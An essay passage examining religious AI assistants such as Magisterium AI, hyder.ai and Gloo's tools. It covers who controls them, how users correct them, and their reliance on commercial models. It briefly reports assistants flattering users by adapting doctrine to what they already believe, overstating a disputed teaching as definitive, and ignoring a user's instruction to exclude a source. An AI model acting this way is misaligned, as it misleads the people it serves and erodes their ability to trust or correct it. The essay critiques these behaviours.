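Magisterium AI is the best documented of these systems. It is named after the Catholic Church's teaching authority, but it belongs to Longbeard, a private company founded and run by Matthew Harvey Sanders, a Canadian convert to Catholicism. It launched in 2023 and by June 2026 drew on more than 32,000 documents, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026). Religion News Service reported at the launch that Philip Larrey, a priest who teaches philosophy in Rome, chaired a product advisory board. The Vatican has not formally approved the tool, as Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* notes.

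*Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) describes how users can correct the assistant by reporting errors, suggesting documents and voting for new features. Ang analysed a little over 350 feedback responses. About 510,000 people had used the system by April 2025, so fewer than one in a thousand had left a response. Only 353 had paid accounts, which would bring in about $1,400 a month at the individual price of $3.99. Longbeard must therefore get most of its money elsewhere, and users may not be the people it most needs to satisfy.

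Ang, a theologian in Rome, also tested the system with three hard questions. The first was how Pope Francis could call all religions paths to God when earlier documents call Catholicism the one true religion. The second was how the Church could reject the death penalty after Thomas Aquinas had defended it. The third was about fifteenth-century popes who let abbots ordain clergy, although canon law reserves ordination to bishops. Ang preferred Magisterium AI's answers to ChatGPT's on the first and third questions and found the two comparable on the second. On the third, ChatGPT had stated flatly that an ordination by such an abbot would be invalid, which the Church has never declared.

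This is a small test. Ang judged the answers himself, and each question already quoted the conflicting texts, so the system had to reconcile them more than find them. On the abbots, it gave a plausible explanation but cited only the Code of Canon Law. When Ang told it to leave a Vatican document out of an answer about blessings, it kept citing the document.

One user's complaint shows how correction can work. Soon after the launch, a user objected when the system explained why women cannot be priests by citing a medieval text, usually attributed to Aquinas, which says that women are in a "state of subjection". By May 2025 the system gave the same conclusion but cited a 1994 papal letter and the Catechism instead. Most readers would find the new answer less offensive, but it leaves out a reason that Catholics once gave. Someone who follows MacIntyre in treating a tradition as an argument would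 want to know that the reason for keeping the rule had changed.

Ang suggests that the developers should usually rank newer documents above older ones, weightier authorities above lesser ones, and language that still makes sense today above language that doesn't. He acknowledges that these standards conflict, since Augustine is older than many theologians with less authority. Whoever writes the ranking therefore has to make theological judgments.

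The theologian Phyllis Zagano (2025) found a problem that matters more than tone when she asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It replied that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained as deacons, and relied partly on two recent articles from a conservative academic journal. But a worldwide synod of the Church had left the question open. Zagano has long argued for women deacons, so she is a party to this dispute. Still, people who disagree with her about deacons can accept her complaint if they accept that the dispute is ongoing.

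Sanders (2025) told an audience at a London church that Catholic data is "radically consistent", "does not contradict itself", and is therefore efficient for training AI. A believer may reasonably hold that the Church's defined doctrines never contradict one another, but Longbeard's library contains much else, and all three of Ang's questions came from apparent contradictions in the tradition. A developer who expects consistency is more likely to miss a case like the deacons.

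### Which scholar do you follow?

Raza Merchant, the founder of hyder.ai, built the chatbot around the sources, history and scholarship of Shia Islam, the religion's second-largest branch. He told Brown that general-purpose models have plenty of information about Islam but often lack the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Where scholars legitimately disagree, he wants hyder.ai to make that clear and identify the relevant position, "rather than presenting one opinion as universally binding".

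This aim suits the tradition because most Shia Muslims belong to a branch in which lay people normally follow the rulings of one senior jurist. Two believers can therefore ask the same practical question and need different answers. If jurists disagreed about how far a grown child must defer to parents about moving abroad, the eldest child would need their own jurist's ruling. An assistant that averaged the rulings would give advice that no jurist had given.

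Merchant describes what he intends hyder.ai to do, and Brown reports no test of whether it does so. Some evidence supports the general approach. A researcher writing for ZMO, a research centre in Berlin, scored answers about Islam for accuracy, citations, scope and cultural sensitivity. A specialist system that used retrieval scored best, while general models tended to over-generalise and cite poorly. However, one person did the scoring, and good citations don't show that the library is balanced.

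Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, asks whether a group that trains a model to represent a religion also shapes how users understand that religion. It surely does, as a Sunday school does. The difference is that parents can see who teaches there and can usually find out when two teachers disagree.

Some religious assistants have much narrower libraries than hyder.ai. The assistant on the Russian site umma.ru uses the Quran, the Prophet's example and scholars' opinions, but also relies heavily on the works of one man, Shamil Alyautdinov, according to the site's *About Islamic AI*. Ismaili Gnosis says its chatbot answers exclusively from the website's own research. Both makers are open about this, and a user who wants a particular view can get it. But in these descriptions, neither maker promises to show what critics of that view would say.

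### Churches as customers

Gloo, based in Colorado, supplies software and AI tools to churches and large religious charities. It is listed on Nasdaq, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*, so it answers to shareholders. A church that dislikes its tools can stop paying for them, which gives the church more power than an individual user has, but its members have only as much influence as their pastor allows.

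Gloo has also developed a benchmark, Flourishing AI, to measure how much AI contributes to people's well-being. It could be useful to churches of every kind, but an answer could score well and still misstate what a particular church teaches about caring for parents. Gloo also sells AI tools, so it has an obvious conflict of interest in writing the standard for judging them, even if the standard is a good one.

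The religious freedom scholar Dennis Petri writes in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* that Gloo's chatbot adjusts its spiritual answers to what the user already believes. Gloo has a practical reason to do this, since Baptists and Catholics both use its products and neither wants the other's doctrine. But it also makes the user's present beliefs the standard. If the eldest child believes that duties to parents end at eighteen, such an assistant could treat that belief as their faith, even if their church has taught otherwise for centuries.

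### Monks without monasteries

Other religious AI comes from no community. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, August 2026) reports on AI-generated figures with huge audiences. Dazed's *Can AI gurus answer our most burning spiritual questions?* (2026) describes fake monks and a glamorous Jesus as digital influencers "here to profit from our search for meaning".

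Like the fake monks, Longbeard and hyder.ai have no formal mandate, but their users know who is responsible and which tradition's sources the assistant is supposed to follow. Anyone can tell Sanders that he has got the synod wrong, and Zagano did so in print. A follower who doubts an invented monk can't ask which monastery trained him, and no monastery can discipline him. Students can at least complain to the living gurus who, according to ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), have added their own chatbots.

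Complaints from a real community can be effective. In 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the Catholic faith, launched an AI priest called Father Justin. It soon removed the character's priestly role, largely because of complaints from people who had tested it, as one of them recounts in The Lamp's *Electric Priest*. Unlike the owner of an anonymous account, the organisation had a reputation among Catholics to protect.

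Community projects can also move towards invented teachers. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek’s Knowhow Fuels an AI Chatbot for the Muslim World* (2025) reported that the Malaysian company behind NurAI, an assistant for Muslims, planned to add AI avatars of Islamic scholars. Ang discusses a proposal to let users talk to simulated saints, and he sees some educational value in it, with warnings. He also reports that when someone told GPT-4o to answer as Jesus, its reply included "I have never left your side," which would be no more appropriate with a footnote to the Gospels.

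### Does it tell believers what they want to hear?

Petri was invited to help train a conservative chatbot. He shares some conservative views but declined because he wanted a tool that would help him find out when he was wrong, rather than one that agreed with him. He also thinks a worldview that anyone can install with a few instructions is superficial.

TrueCatholic AI's *Unapologetically Catholic* illustrates how easily a commercial model can be given a religious persona. Its makers wrote a "charter" of instructions and loaded it into commercial models. By their count, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 39 violations to none, and its grade rose from F to A. The makers ran this test themselves, and a model should do better once it has instructions written for the purpose. Still, the result shows that a maker can change a model's religious answers without retraining it, and could presumably change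 them again just as easily.

Petri's objection is strongest against an assistant that adapts to each user. An assistant that follows a tradition's texts can contradict the person asking. Zagano got an answer she thought was plainly wrong. Sanders tells of a Brazilian programmer who began using Magisterium AI to attack Catholicism, came to think the Church might be right, and was preparing to join it. He now works for Longbeard. This is the founder's own story and doesn't show how often such changes happen, but the programmer clearly wasn't looking for agreement.

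A tool that challenges its users can still confirm its maker's opinions. A Catholic who opposes women deacons would have been very satisfied with the answer Zagano received. To counter this kind of confirmation, an assistant has to report the best argument for the side its maker rejects. Merchant's aim for hyder.ai comes closest to that. Outsiders could check whether the assistant does this by asking scholars on each side of a dispute if they recognise their own position in its answer.

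### "No one is answering at all"

In New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, the Catholic writer Marc Barnes objects to religious chatbots even when their answers are correct. He asked Magisterium AI what God wanted from his life. The reply contained a good-morning greeting, a "correct-ish generality", a wish that he would find peace and a recommended prayer. Barnes points out that nobody had wished him anything. He argues that Christians learn the faith from witnesses, people who vouch for what they say because they believe it and try to live by it.

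MacIntyre's view that people learn a practice by taking part in it supports some of this. A person can read every rule about fasting and still not know how their grandmother treated a guest who forgot it was a fast day. Swami Sarvapriyananda, the Hindu monk whom Anthropic consulted, similarly told Anis that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality".

Sanders replies that Magisterium AI is a library, and that nobody seeks communion with a card catalogue. He says people find what they need there and then take it into prayer, conversation and parish life. In his London lecture he called the tool an "off-ramp" that gets people away from their screens. This is a good defence of a search tool, but Magisterium AI also produces messages expressing hope that its users find peace, which a card catalogue does not. Longbeard could remove these messages and keep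 all the documents.

Longbeard's next product will be harder to defend as a kind of library. The company plans to launch Ephrem, a personal companion that responds to moral and spiritual questions, in 2027. Sanders has compared it to "putting a saint in your pocket".

Barnes also points out that Western churches emptied while Catholics were producing their own newspapers, radio, television and websites. He concedes that these media may have slowed the decline, so this evidence is largely inconclusive. His better evidence comes from his own town, where few young people have smartphones and people hear about parties by word of mouth. They already have feast days, book clubs and neighbours who knock on the door, so an online substitute has little to offer them.

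Most people do not live in such a town. Sanders says some of Magisterium AI's users would never walk into a parish but feel safe asking a computer hard questions. If the eldest child takes the job, they might live hours from the nearest congregation of their own faith. Barnes would still prefer an assistant that didn't talk, but he might grudgingly approve of one that explained a ruling and then helped them find that congregation.

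Barnes suggests in passing that a chatbot might suit Islam better than Christianity, because he thinks of Islam as more of a religion of the book. Muslims also learn to pray by standing beside other people, and the custom of following a particular jurist depends on trusting a person. Zetrix AI says its assistant, NurAI, always encourages users to consult qualified scholars on religious matters.

### Someone else's model

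A community can own its documents while relying on another company's model to turn them into advice. Zetrix built NurAI on open technology from the Chinese company DeepSeek. TrueCatholic's charter runs on models from companies such as Anthropic. Barnes assumes that Magisterium AI also licenses a larger company's model, though he is guessing which one.

For the eldest child's question, the retrieved passages might include the commandment to honour one's parents and a jurist's ruling on financial support, but they would probably not cover the salary, the siblings or the parents' claim that they will be fine. The underlying model has to fill in the rest, and may do so with the same lean towards personal choice that researchers found in general assistants. The reply could quote scripture and then recommend that the user do what feels right for them.

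Developers could measure how much an assistant's advice depends on the underlying model by connecting one community's library to three different models, giving each the same family dilemmas, and having community members compare the advice without knowing which model produced it. If the replies differed only in style, dependence would be a minor worry. If one model's advice to the eldest was usually to go and another's was to stay, choosing a supplier would be a religious decision as well as a technical one.

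Sanders warns that people who rely on a few companies' models will become "digital serfs", and he appeals to subsidiarity, as Pope Leo later did. Ephrem is supposed to run on a family's own computer. When a question is too hard, it will remove identifying details, send the question to a large commercial model, and check the reply against Catholic sources before showing it. This check might catch a reply that called suffering meaningless, but it would be more likely to miss one that contradicted no doctrine and never mentioned the younger sister.

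Dependence on a supplier can also be partial. A group that downloads an open model can keep using it even if the supplier changes its policies, whereas a supplier can alter or withdraw a model that the group only rents. Religious communities have relied on outside printers for centuries without adopting the printers' beliefs, although a printer, unlike a model, doesn't compose new sentences for each reader.

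Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took control at a different point. It asked speakers of te reo Māori to record their language, used the recordings to build speech recognition, and kept the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, so that outside companies could not take it without permission. Its authority is easier to defend than Longbeard's because the task is narrower. A grandmother's words can be transcribed without anyone having to decide whether her grandchildren must obey them. A community that wanted to start small could do the same with its own archive.

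### Choosing a tradition from a menu

Catholics can already choose between Magisterium AI, TrueCatholic, Truthly and Acutis AI. Acutis AI had about 5,000 users when the Catholic Standard profiled its makers, who wanted it to be as useful as ChatGPT for ordinary tasks but with "a Catholic lens". The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?* observes that groups with different ideas of the good all use essentially the same techniques. Someone scrolling through these products might feel that faith had become an app setting, like language.

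Sandel would recognise this as the consumerist vision he complained about, but choosing a tool is different from choosing a bond to a family or tradition. An eldest child from a Shia family who picks hyder.ai did not pick their family, and may want the assistant because they already feel bound by the tradition and need to know what it requires of them. People can also choose a tradition and later find that it has become part of who they are. Sanders became curious about Catholicism because of a high-school crush.

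What users do when they dislike an answer matters more. Suppose an assistant tells the eldest that they owe their parents more than money, and the eldest tries two other religious assistants before one says that money is enough. The eldest has switched to get the answer they wanted. Someone who leaves Magisterium AI because it misreported the synod has a reason that other Catholics can examine, but an app store records both users as lost customers.

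People shop around for congregations too, but someone who leaves one may lose friends, a choir and people who helped when they were ill, while leaving an assistant takes a minute. The assistant's maker therefore has a reason to soften unwelcome teaching, much as makers of general assistants have a reason to let them flatter users. A maker who wanted to resist this could publish the assistant's sources and a record of changed answers, so that members could see whether answers changed because of new scholarship or only because of complaints.

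Sometimes the user has not chosen the assistant. Sanders imagines Ephrem gathering a Catholic family's calendars, emails, health records and financial documents and keeping them at home, out of reach of corporations. That would give many families more privacy. But the wife whose husband wants her to give up her career has more to fear from him than from an advertiser. If he sets up the device, he may be able to read what she asks it, including whether she is allowed to refuse. Each adult would need an account that no one else in the house could open, and the wife would still need another way to get advice if she didn't trust the assistant.
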